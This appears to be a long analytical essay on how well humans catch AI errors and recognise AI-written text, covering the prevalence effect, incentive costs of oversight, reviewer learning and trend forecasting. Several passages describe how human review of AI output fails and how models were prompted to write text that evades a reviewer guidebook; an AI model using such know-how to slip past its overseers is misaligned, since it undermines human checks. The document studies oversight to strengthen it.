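So far the reviewers have caught a fixed share of each kind of error. Experiments on visual search suggest that this share falls when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, loosely like an X-ray of a suitcase. People could look for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

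In a later experiment, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. The same threats appeared at a rate of either 20 in 40 bags or 20 in 1,000, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reports that people missed about 4 of the 20 at the higher rate and 8 or 9 at the lower. Because the threats were identical, the difference can't be explained by some threats being harder to spot.

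*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) challenged the idea that people fail to see rare targets. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures for tools, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures contained one. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The d′ and c values below are rough calculations from the published averages for the group without that key.

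| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Tools missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

With the key, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses happened because people got used to pressing "absent" and pressed it before they could stop themselves. That fits the average response time of under three seconds. When Wolfe's laboratory later offered a similar option in a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic luggage, the prevalence effect remained.

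Checking an AI's answer is slower work, closer to reading a medical scan. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found 7, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

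The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole 18-point gap. Evans and colleagues argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to try hard when the patients seemed real.

### A shifted criterion more than lower sensitivity

In Fleck and Mitroff's figures, sensitivity (d′) stays at 3.7 while the criterion (c) more than doubles. Each d′ depends on only four to seven false alarms, so the close match is partly luck, but larger datasets show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Experts and novices didn't differ reliably.

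The estimate of 1.8 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues may also have lost some sensitivity. Their results convert to a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, but with only 50 cancers, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

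Becoming more reluctant to flag is often sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and a share p of the items are targets, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 who followed this rule would catch 84% of errors when half the outputs are flawed, 72% when 30% are, and 32% when 5% are. She would make fewer mistakes in total each time, while her ability and the difficulty of the errors stayed the same. The rule changes if misses are worse than false alarms. At an error rate of 5%, if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to 0, and a reviewer who had drifted towards approving outputs would do real harm.

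Lapses of attention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with 10% and 50% target prevalence in 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. Someone who approves items without looking at them loses hits and false alarms in the same proportion. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, hits fell by about a quarter from the most to the least frequent targets, while false alarms fell by about nine tenths, so lapses can't be the whole explanation there.

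Whether the effect carries over to AI review depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every item whether they had been right, and suggest that such experiments overstate the effect in workplaces without immediate feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as targets once clear ones became rare. Reviewers of AI output often don't find out whether their verdicts were right, so some might start objecting to trivial errors as serious ones disappear, which would raise false alarms and perhaps the hit rate.

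Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people labelling medical images and found that the prevalence effect persisted after several people's answers were pooled. In one experiment with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling made the miss rate worse. For example, if each of seven people independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote misses about 61%.

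How rare a particular kind of target is also seems to affect how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it in 92% of cases. For the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they did so in only 27%. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see. Still, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could make dozens of different kinds of error, most of them very rare.

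### When the AI is rarely wrong

A direct test would vary how often an AI is wrong and count the errors its reviewers miss. *Counting the Bandages* does this, but with an AI as the reviewer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-drafted summaries of company accounts, and its instructions included the error rate. Each lookup cost 3 minutes and each error that escaped cost 10 hours, so checking every line paid off only if the error rate was above

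27 minutes / 600 minutes = 4.5%.

At these prices, an ideal reviewer would check every line at an error rate of 5% but not at 4%. The AI reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, but not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted. The paper notes that this result is not direct evidence about people.

An older field experiment by Dell'Acqua, described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, varied the accuracy of the AI that recruiters used. The 181 recruiters each received 44 résumés and either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Those with a weaker AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically. This supports the idea that people check a reliable system less, but automatic acceptance is a different measure from missed errors.

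*Bias in the Loop* tested the effect of first impressions on 2,784 people who checked figures an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. The first three tables were all correct for some participants and all contained errors for others. This design can show whether an early run of good answers makes people less watchful, but not how many errors they would miss at a steady 5% error rate compared with a steady 30%.

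### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that even supervisors who could catch the errors will need more pay to keep looking for them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

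A simplified calculation, not their full model, shows how this can happen. Suppose checking an output takes effort worth $1 to the supervisor and always reveals an error. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus b whenever no error gets through. A supervisor who checks earns b − 1. One who approves everything earns the bonus whenever the AI happens to be right, or (1 − p)b on average. Checking is worthwhile for the supervisor only if

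b − 1 ≥ (1 − p)b, which means b ≥ 1/p.

The bonus must therefore be at least $3.33 per output when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, $20 at 5% and $100 at 1%. If each error that gets through costs the employer $1,000, checking saves an average of $50 per output at a 5% error rate, more than the $20 bonus. At 1%, the employer would be paying a $100 bonus to save an average of $10, and would do better to stop paying for checks, even though each one takes only $1 of effort.

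The result assumes that the employer can't observe effort or impose heavy fines for misses. The employer could also plant known errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If supervisors can't tell planted errors from real ones, raising the share of flawed outputs from 1% to 10% this way would reduce the necessary bonus from $100 to $10 and might also counteract the prevalence effect.

Cachon advises making inspection faster or easier, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the calculation above, halving the effort halves the bonus. But a new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* helped people find errors faster and made them more confident without meaningfully improving their accuracy.

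### Half-flawed test sets and real use

Experimenters often make half of their items flawed, because this yields the most information from a given number of judgments. Medical researchers know the drawback, which is that targets can be much rarer in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* compares the standard laboratory search, where 50% of trials contain a target, with breast screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer.

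If half the items are flawed in every generation's test, rarity doesn't affect the detection trend. The selection effect remains if the flawed items are errors the models really made. In use, both effects operate, and detection can fall more steeply. We can add rarity to the earlier example if we assume that reviewers' criterion shifts about as much as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. Compared with a half-flawed test, the shift would be roughly 0.15 standard deviations at an error rate of 30% and 0.55 at 5%. At the newer model's 5% error rate, this would lower the hit rate from 80% to 61% for easy errors (z falls from 0.84 to 0.29) and from 30% to 14% for hard ones.

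| What the experiment presents | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same errors for both models, half of items flawed | 65% | 65% |
| Each model's own errors, half of items flawed | 65% | 40% |
| Each model's own errors, at their natural rate | 60% | 24% |

With the same reviewers and no change in their sensitivity, the detection rate can stay flat, drop 25 points or drop 36 points. Even in the last row, undetected errors per 100 outputs fall from about 12 to 4. The size of the extra drop is a guess, because the shifts used to calculate it come from people looking for tools in pictures, and reviewers without feedback may shift less or not at all.

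To separate these effects, a study has to report hit rates by error type and difficulty for each model, along with the false alarm rate. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the verdicts under study, for example by how often a separate group of specialists finds each error. Otherwise any error that reviewers miss counts as hard by definition, and a real loss of ability would look like selection for harder errors. The study also has to report what share of the items shown to reviewers were flawed, what reviewers knew about that share, whether they received feedback, and the model's error rate in ordinary use.

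With those figures, readers can recalculate the detection rate for a fixed mix of errors. In the example, weighting the newer model's hit rates by the older model's 70/30 mix gives 65% for both models when half the outputs in the test are flawed, so the 25-point drop disappears. At natural error rates, the same weighting gives 60% for the older model and 47% for the newer one. Comparing false alarms would show whether that remaining drop came from a shifted criterion or from lower sensitivity.

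## Reviewers differ, and they learn

The calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers' ability never changed. But studies recruit different people for each new model, and people differ widely in how well they recognise AI output. They also learn from experience, both during experiments and outside them. Either factor could produce a trend in detection even if the models' outputs stayed the same, or hide a real one. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns authorship detection.

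### Five frequent users and one mistake in 300

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports the best human scores, which come from a small group of freelancers. They judged whether 300 non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. Half the articles came from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a language model wrote a counterpart to each article from its title and subtitle. The reviewers saw five batches of 60, one article at a time and without the titles, and never learned which of their answers were right.

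The researchers deliberately made later batches harder. The AI articles in the first two came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the third, GPT-4o also paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, the researchers paid the reviewers to list the clues they relied on, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using the guidebook.

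Five people who often used language models for writing judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once, on an undisguised o1-pro article. On the first batch, they individually flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% to 4% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.2). Four other people, who had never used such models or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones (d′ of about 0.1), although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Four people are a tiny sample, but larger samples have done no better. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50% to 52% of the time about AI-written self-presentations.

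Russell and colleagues chose the five partly by their scores, so the group's results don't show that frequent use makes people good detectors. In a pilot with five freelancers, only one did well, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and gave them five articles that most of the pilot group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch. Four of those five reached the required 54 correct answers out of 60, so six of the ten frequent users didn't qualify.

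This selection inflates the scores on the first batch, because those articles were the entrance test. It can't explain the other four batches, where all 240 articles were new and the majority still made only one mistake. The study shows that some people can detect AI articles almost perfectly, but not what share of frequent users can, or whether they became good through use. One of the four weak reviewers also used language models daily, though not for writing.

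Professional knowledge of a type of text seems to help much less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Experienced coaches judging training plans and journal reviewers judging surgery abstracts also had trouble.

### Specialists in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also looked for the upper limit of human ability, with 19 reviewers judging texts in their native languages. Six were final-year undergraduates who had spent a year or two researching how to detect machine text. The others were master's students, doctoral students and postdocs trained in natural language processing. The reviewers were right 87.6% of the time on average across 16 datasets, which covered nine languages and 11 models.

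Most of these tests showed a human and a machine text side by side. A reviewer who gets 88% right in pairs would get about 79% right with single texts, so the specialists probably did much worse than Russell and colleagues' five. Accuracy also ranged from 50% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic dialect tweets to 100% on Russian news. Many of the datasets had only one judge, so we can't tell how much of that range comes from the texts and how much from the reader. All five people who judged the same Chinese answers scored 99% or 100%.

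There were no lay reviewers for comparison, but Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Guo and colleagues asked eight experts and nine laypeople to judge text from GPT-3.5. The experts averaged about 90% in English and 93% in Chinese, and the laypeople 48% and 54%. The two groups therefore differed by roughly 40 points on the same model.

Even specialists did worse when the instructions to the models changed. The reviewers wrote new prompts to remove the differences they had noticed, then judged new output from the same models on 13 of the datasets, with an average accuracy of 72.5%. Four of the five reviewers in Russell and colleagues' study did no worse on disguised articles, so experience protects against only some disguises.

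### Practice helps when people get feedback

People differ widely in how well they spot the sentence where a passage switches from human to machine writing, and they improve. Dugan and colleagues analysed 21,646 rounds of a game in which 241 students on an artificial intelligence course looked for that sentence. A player earned 5 points for choosing the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence of delay, and nothing for choosing one too early. Students averaged 2.08 points per round, compared with 1.31 for random guessing, but some of those who played at least 20 rounds averaged more than 3.8.

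One group received course credit for playing for half an hour, and its scores did not improve with the number of rounds (a correlation of −0.06). The other group earned credit in proportion to its points and had a detailed guide to the errors that language models make, and its scores improved (a correlation of 0.42). All players saw the correct answer after each round, so feedback alone wasn't enough to improve the first group's scores. But the study can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward, and the second group also played about three times as many rounds per person.

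Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested feedback more directly in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They had GPT-4o continue 672 Czech texts, ranging from blogs to fiction, each in its original style. Then they showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the original continuation and one from GPT-4o's, and asked which a person had written. Each participant judged 17 pairs, plus three that checked attention. About half learned the answer after every pair, and the others saw only their total score at the end.

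People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, enough to raise a person's accuracy from 55% at the start to roughly 75% at the end. Without feedback, accuracy did not change significantly over the session. Practice raised accuracy only to about 55% in Clark and colleagues' study, but their reviewers practiced on just three examples.

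Feedback hardly changed people's average confidence (4.2 on a seven-point scale with it, 4.3 without), but it did change when they felt confident. Without feedback, people became less accurate as their confidence rose, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the highest rating. With feedback, their most confident answers were usually correct.

Part of the reason was that participants tended to attribute the more readable passage to a person, even though they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this tendency. A few participants without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a rule that favored the wrong answer, but nobody with feedback showed that pattern.

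Participants who used AI more often did no better in either group, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. The Czech researchers asked participants how often they used AI, not whether they wrote or edited with it, and did not select anyone by score. The texts were also much shorter, and GPT-4o continued a person's writing instead of producing an article in its own style. So far, there is better evidence that feedback improves detection than that everyday use does.

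The gain may also be narrow. All the AI passages came from one version of GPT-4o, and nobody tested whether participants kept the skill for a month or could apply it to another model.

Accuracy can rise over a session without any learning. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people's judgments of news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30, which the researchers attribute to learning followed by fatigue. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so anyone who gradually became more willing to answer "machine" would have scored higher without getting better at telling the two kinds of text apart. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), by the same researchers on the same website, reports such a drift towards "machine" early in the session. The later paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, since 1,054 participants with at least five judgments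 each would have made at least 5,270 judgments, not the 2,318 it reports.

### Learned cues go out of date

Experience with one model can make it harder to detect the next model's output. This happened to Annotator 3, one of the five successful reviewers in Russell and colleagues' study. The table shows the share of AI articles flagged, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

| AI articles from | All five reviewers | Annotator 3 | The other four |
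|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 95% |
| o1-pro, disguised | 74% | 0% | 93% |

Annotator 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" as signs of a human writer, which worked until o1-pro began to use them. This one annotator's reliance on that rule accounts for the whole fall in the average hit rate from GPT-4o to o1-pro, which was 13 points, or 19 when o1-pro disguised its writing.

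Annotator 2 had a milder version of the problem. This reviewer relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, had never used Claude, and flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-generated. The majority vote hid both failures because the five reviewers looked for different things. One paid attention to flow, another to whether quotations sounded natural, and a third noticed that most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

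The public probably goes through something similar on a larger scale, as reviewers' reliance on answer length in the GPT-5 experiment suggests. A study repeated with each new generation therefore measures the combined effect of changes in the model and in the public.

The testing date matters for the same reason. If researchers test older models long after release and the newest one immediately, the difference in timing itself produces a decline in measured detection.

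Inviting the same people back for each round removes differences between groups but gives participants practice. If they are also told the right answers, the Czech results suggest that they can improve a good deal after only 20 pairs. Withholding feedback should reduce this learning but may not prevent it, since the readers of Turing test transcripts in Rathi and colleagues' experiment improved without feedback.

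### Changing platforms and borrowed answers

The places where researchers usually recruit reviewers have changed along with the models. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the main studies of GPT-2 and GPT-3 recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, or from universities. Later studies of GPT-3.5 used Prolific or small groups of experts. A trend line drawn through these studies would therefore compare different groups of reviewers as well as different models.

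Going back to MTurk wouldn't restore the original conditions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on MTurk and Prolific about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and used these records and the answers to identify people who had probably written at least one answer with a language model. On the standard version of the survey, the share was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. These are estimates, because the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. A detection test that asks only for a click may tempt people less than a survey with written answers, but many detection studies, including those by Zhao and colleagues and Russell and colleagues, ask reviewers to explain their verdicts in writing.

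A reviewer who pastes the text into a chatbot and copies its verdict turns a test of human detection into a test of AI detection. This could hide a decline. In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-5 round, people were right about 61% of the time on average and GPT-5 itself about 90%. If 30% of reviewers had copied GPT-5's answers, the score would have been

70% × 61% + 30% × 90% ≈ 70%.

The fall from the GPT-4 round, where people averaged about 75%, would then have shrunk from 14 points to 5.

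Reviewers who copy a chatbot's answers could also create an apparent decline in human detection. When Russell and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o whether an AI had written each article, it flagged all of GPT-4o's articles, 57% of o1-pro's and 7% of the disguised ones. A crowd that relied on its answers would seem to lose the ability to detect AI within a few months.

### Reviewers compared with generations

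The table shows some of these differences in one-item d′, alongside the two main comparisons between generations of text models. The values are approximate. Where the published figures don't allow a correction for reviewers favoring one answer, the calculation assumes they favored neither.

| What differs | d′ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Clark and colleagues) | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
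| With and without feedback (Milička and colleagues) | 0.55 and 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Portrait judges in their twenties and sixties (Kim and colleagues) | 2.4 and 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Selected frequent users and other reviewers (Russell and colleagues) | 3.2 and 0.1 | 3.1 |

Judging seventeen pairs with feedback changed reviewers' d′ by nearly as much as a new model generation did. The last two gaps in the table are several times larger, but they compare extreme groups, and a study's average shifts only to the extent that its mix of reviewers changes. Suppose skilled reviewers are right 94% of the time and everyone else 52%. If the skilled share rises from 5% to 20%, average accuracy rises from about 54% to 60%. That would offset most of the 8-point fall between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in Clark and colleagues' experiment. A plausible change in recruitment can shift average accuracy about as much as a new model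 generation does, but the change would have to be much more drastic to account for the biggest gaps in the table.

Dugan and colleagues' data allow a more direct check, because players judged text from the largest GPT-2 in two separate rounds. Between the first and second rounds, the average score fell from 2.00 points to 1.36 for recipes, and from 2.50 to 1.74 for stories generated with the most random word choice. The drop wasn't general, since scores for the other five combinations of genre and randomness changed by 0.2 points or less. By comparison, players scored 2.26 on stories by the smallest GPT-2 and 1.65 on stories by the largest, the biggest effect of any model property in the study. The paper doesn't say who played in the second round.

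Still, comparing the two models across rounds would have been misleading. Players averaged 2.00 on GPT-2's recipes in the first round and 1.60 on GPT-3's in the second, which looks like a clear decline between generations. Within the second round, however, players scored lower on GPT-2's recipes than on GPT-3's, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two models.

### Separating the model from the public

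Fixed recruitment rules are the simplest protection. Each round would use the same platform, payment, screening and age quotas, and would ask people how often they use AI and whether they write with it. Researchers can then weight the results to a fixed mix of ages and habits. This holds the share of experienced users constant, which is necessary for finding out whether the new model's output is harder to detect. A measure of how well the public can detect AI this year should instead reflect any growth in that share.

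The rules can't stop the platform from changing, so each round also needs a record of AI use during the task. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, and asking directly about AI. They found no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, but use was so rare among those not asked that the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. Supervised sessions would be more secure, but the group would be smaller and less varied.

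Comparing a panel of returning reviewers with a fresh sample can show how much practice contributes. If both groups judge the same items and the panel does better, the difference combines the effect of earlier rounds with the effect of losing members who didn't enjoy the task. Although the panel keeps the same people, their knowledge changes between rounds because they use new AI systems like everyone else.

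To measure what the public has learned, researchers can show old outputs to new reviewers. Items that appear unchanged in every round are called anchor items. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Reviewers in 2024 | Reviewers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's outputs | 75% | 85% |
| New model's outputs | | 65% |

Detection falls by 10 points when each model's outputs are judged by reviewers from its own year. The anchor items show that reviewers became 10 points better at spotting the old model, so the new model is 20 points harder for the same people to detect. If the 2026 reviewers had also scored 65% on the old outputs, the entire fall would have come from a change in the reviewers.

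ELIZA served as an anchor in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. But people recognize a 1960s chatbot by different signs than a modern model, so its score could stay flat while people learned, or forgot, how GPT-4 writes. Good anchors would come from several recent generations, with human texts collected at the same time. Researchers would have to keep these texts unpublished, because people who had seen the answers online, or chatbots trained on them, would raise the anchor scores and make the public seem better at detecting AI output than it is.

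## Fitting a line to the results

To forecast detection, a researcher has to choose a capability scale to plot the measured scores against and a curve to fit to them. The scores don't determine either choice, and both can change the forecast.

### Four ways to measure capability

Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of parameters. This suited the eight GPT-3 models, which had all trained on the same amount of text and differed mainly in size. The same plot is no longer practical for OpenAI's models, because the company hasn't published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5. A parameter count also doesn't show how training changes a model of a given size. The models Wen and colleagues trained had 7 billion parameters both before and after RLHF, but reviewers approved 18 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong outputs afterwards.

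Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For an ordinary language model it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens of text, so it reflects the amount of data as well as the model's size. The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so the fitted line has the same slope whether the scale is parameters or compute. Compute doesn't account for better data or methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. It also omits the computation that a reasoning model does while answering. For most recent models, the available figures are outside estimates.

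Release dates are public and exact, and planners often want a forecast in years. But models with the same release date can differ in how easily people detect their output. Developers release small and large models on the same day, and the two portrait generators in the study by Kim and colleagues were available in the same month, yet their detection rates differed by eight or nine points. A trend plotted by date also reflects everything else that changes over time, including the reviewers.

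Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and coding, into one score per model. This allows comparisons between models from different companies even if their sizes are secret. Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

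The index doesn't measure how human a model sounds, so a model's score and the naturalness of its prose can change independently. Its zero point is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius, so saying that GPT-5 is 19% more capable than GPT-4 makes no sense, and a power law in the index would be meaningless. Straight lines and curves that fall by a fixed percentage per point don't have this problem. Scores can also differ slightly between editions of the index, so a long-running study should state which edition it uses.

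### Raw accuracy runs through chance

Accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 52% for the largest, which has 1,400 times as many parameters. That is about 3.15 tenfold increases, so a straight line through the two ends drops by

24 points / 3.15 = 7.6 points

for each tenfold increase. The next one would bring accuracy to 44%, and after about seven the line would reach zero.

A score of 44% would mean that reviewers had noticed a real difference and misread it, as they did with GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt. A fall from 76% to 52% isn't evidence that reviewers will do this next.

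A power law in raw accuracy has the same fault, and the one fitted to these eight models drops below 50% at about 250 billion parameters. A better curve treats chance as a floor:

accuracy = 50% + A × r^s,

where s is the number of tenfold increases in size since the smallest model, A is that model's margin above chance, and r is the share of the margin that survives each increase. Fitted to the eight points, r is about 0.47, so the margin roughly halves with every tenfold increase.

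| Curve fitted to all eight models | 125 million (measured: 76%) | 175 billion (measured: 52%) | 1.75 trillion | 17.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 71% | 50% | 44% | 37% |
| Power law | 71% | 51% | 46% | 41% |
| Halving margin above chance | 76% | 52% | 51% | 51% |

All three curves typically miss the measured scores by 3.2 to 3.5 points. The floored curve fits the two ends better but misses the 350-million-parameter model by more than seven points. Even eight models tested under one protocol therefore can't show which curve is right. The floored curve is still preferable because the other two give implausible forecasts.

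Fitting d′ instead of accuracy also helps, because d′ separates people's ability to detect AI output from their tendency to answer "AI" and doesn't compress differences in ability when accuracy is near 100%.

A straight line in d′ still crosses zero, however. Under proportional decay, d′ loses a fixed percentage for each point of capability, so it approaches zero without reaching it. That seems reasonable for models that answer in their own style. It would be wrong for models instructed to pass as human, since reviewers' d′ against GPT-4.5 with a persona was about −0.9. For those models, the researcher has to estimate the floor instead of setting it at zero, and that requires data from models near the floor.

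### An illustration with GPT-4 and GPT-5

This example plots the published d′ values from the two rounds by Zhao and colleagues against Epoch's index and extends the trend to 167, the score of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The result is an illustration and should not be used as a forecast.

When reviewers looked for the AI's answer, d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 while the index rose by 24.2 points. A straight line therefore loses 0.59 / 24.2 = 0.024 per point and reaches zero at

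150 + 0.77 / 0.024 ≈ 182.

In the task of finding the human's answer, d′ fell from 1.10 to 0.27, and the line reaches zero at about 158 points, which Astra has already passed. If d′ decays proportionally, in the first task it falls to 57% of its value every 24.2 points. Astra is another 17 points up, about 0.70 times that distance, so the forecast for Astra is 0.77 × 0.57^0.70 ≈ 0.52.

A third possibility is that d′ fell only once, because GPT-5's writing lacked a conspicuous feature of GPT-4's, such as long answers, and has stayed level since. The table shows all three possibilities, with approximate 95% intervals derived from the published ones.

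| Curve through the two points | d′ at 167, finding the AI | d′ at 167, finding the human |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.36 (−0.05 to 0.76) | −0.31 (−0.68 to 0.06) |
| Proportional decay | 0.52 (0.31 to 0.86) | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.37) |
| Single step | 0.77 (0.54 to 0.99) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.48) |

Each of these curves passes exactly through both measured values, so we can't use the data to choose between them. A line and a decay curve are each defined by two numbers, so fitting either one uses up both points and leaves no data to test whether its shape is right.

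The crossing points are even less certain than the values at 167. For finding the AI, a straight line consistent with the published intervals could reach zero anywhere between about 166 and 226. For finding the human, the range is about 152 to 169. Epoch more recently estimated that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the range for finding the AI runs from models that already exist to models more than four years away.

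Having two crossing points is also odd, because reviewers saw the same pairs of answers in both tasks. If the answers had no usable cues for one task, they would have none for the other. Between 158 and 182, the two straight lines together imply that reviewers would usually pick the AI's answer whether they were asked for the AI's or the human's. GPT-4 did this as a judge, so it is possible, but it would mean that the answers still contained cues and reviewers were misreading them.

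A third round of the same size, with Astra's answers, might not show whether the straight line or the decay curve fits better. For finding the AI, the two differ by 0.16 at that point, and the uncertainty of the comparison would be about ±0.46. For finding the human, they differ by 0.41, with an uncertainty of about ±0.42. Only a result far from one of the curves would rule that curve out.

The forecast also depends on the horizontal scale. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, and Astra 13 months after GPT-5. A straight line fitted against release dates gives a d′ of 0.51 for finding the AI at Astra's release. A line fitted against Epoch's index gives 0.36, because capability grew faster between GPT-5 and Astra than between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the date scale, d′ would reach zero around September 2028, or about a year earlier on the index scale if the index rises 14 points a year.

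All the intervals above reflect only the uncertainty from which answer pairs happened to be in the test. They leave out the uncertainty from the new group of human writers in the GPT-5 round, the choice of eight stories, the choice of curve and the scatter of individual models around a trend. A forecast for one new model needs a prediction interval, which is the range where a new observation is likely to fall. Its width depends on the scatter, which can't be estimated from two points.

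### Testing two-point forecasts on machine detectors

There is no long series of human scores for testing such forecasts, but there is one for software detectors. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 programs that detect machine-written text on 29 versions of models from seven families. For each version, it used five kinds of text, from news and stories to biomedical answers, with 150 human and 150 machine texts of each kind.

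They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. Chance is 0.5, and AUROC is comparable to accuracy in a paired test. Human judges can learn or lose interest, but a detection program that stays the same between versions can't, so a change in its AUROC has to come from the texts.

The scores don't fall in every model family. Fast-DetectGPT, which classifies a text by how predictable its wording is to a language model, scored 0.91 on the March 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 0.65 on the October 2024 version. On three successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, its score rose from 0.80 to 0.82 and 0.83. Yu and colleagues say that text from more advanced models in the same family is harder to detect, which is true of several of their comparisons but clearly not of Qwen.

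The results depend as much on the detector as on the model. RADAR, a classifier trained partly on paraphrased text, dropped only from 0.84 to 0.82 between the same two versions of Claude Haiku. The results also vary with the type of text. Fast-DetectGPT lost 8 points on stories and 47 on text in the style of academic papers, while RADAR gained 15 on the academic-style text.

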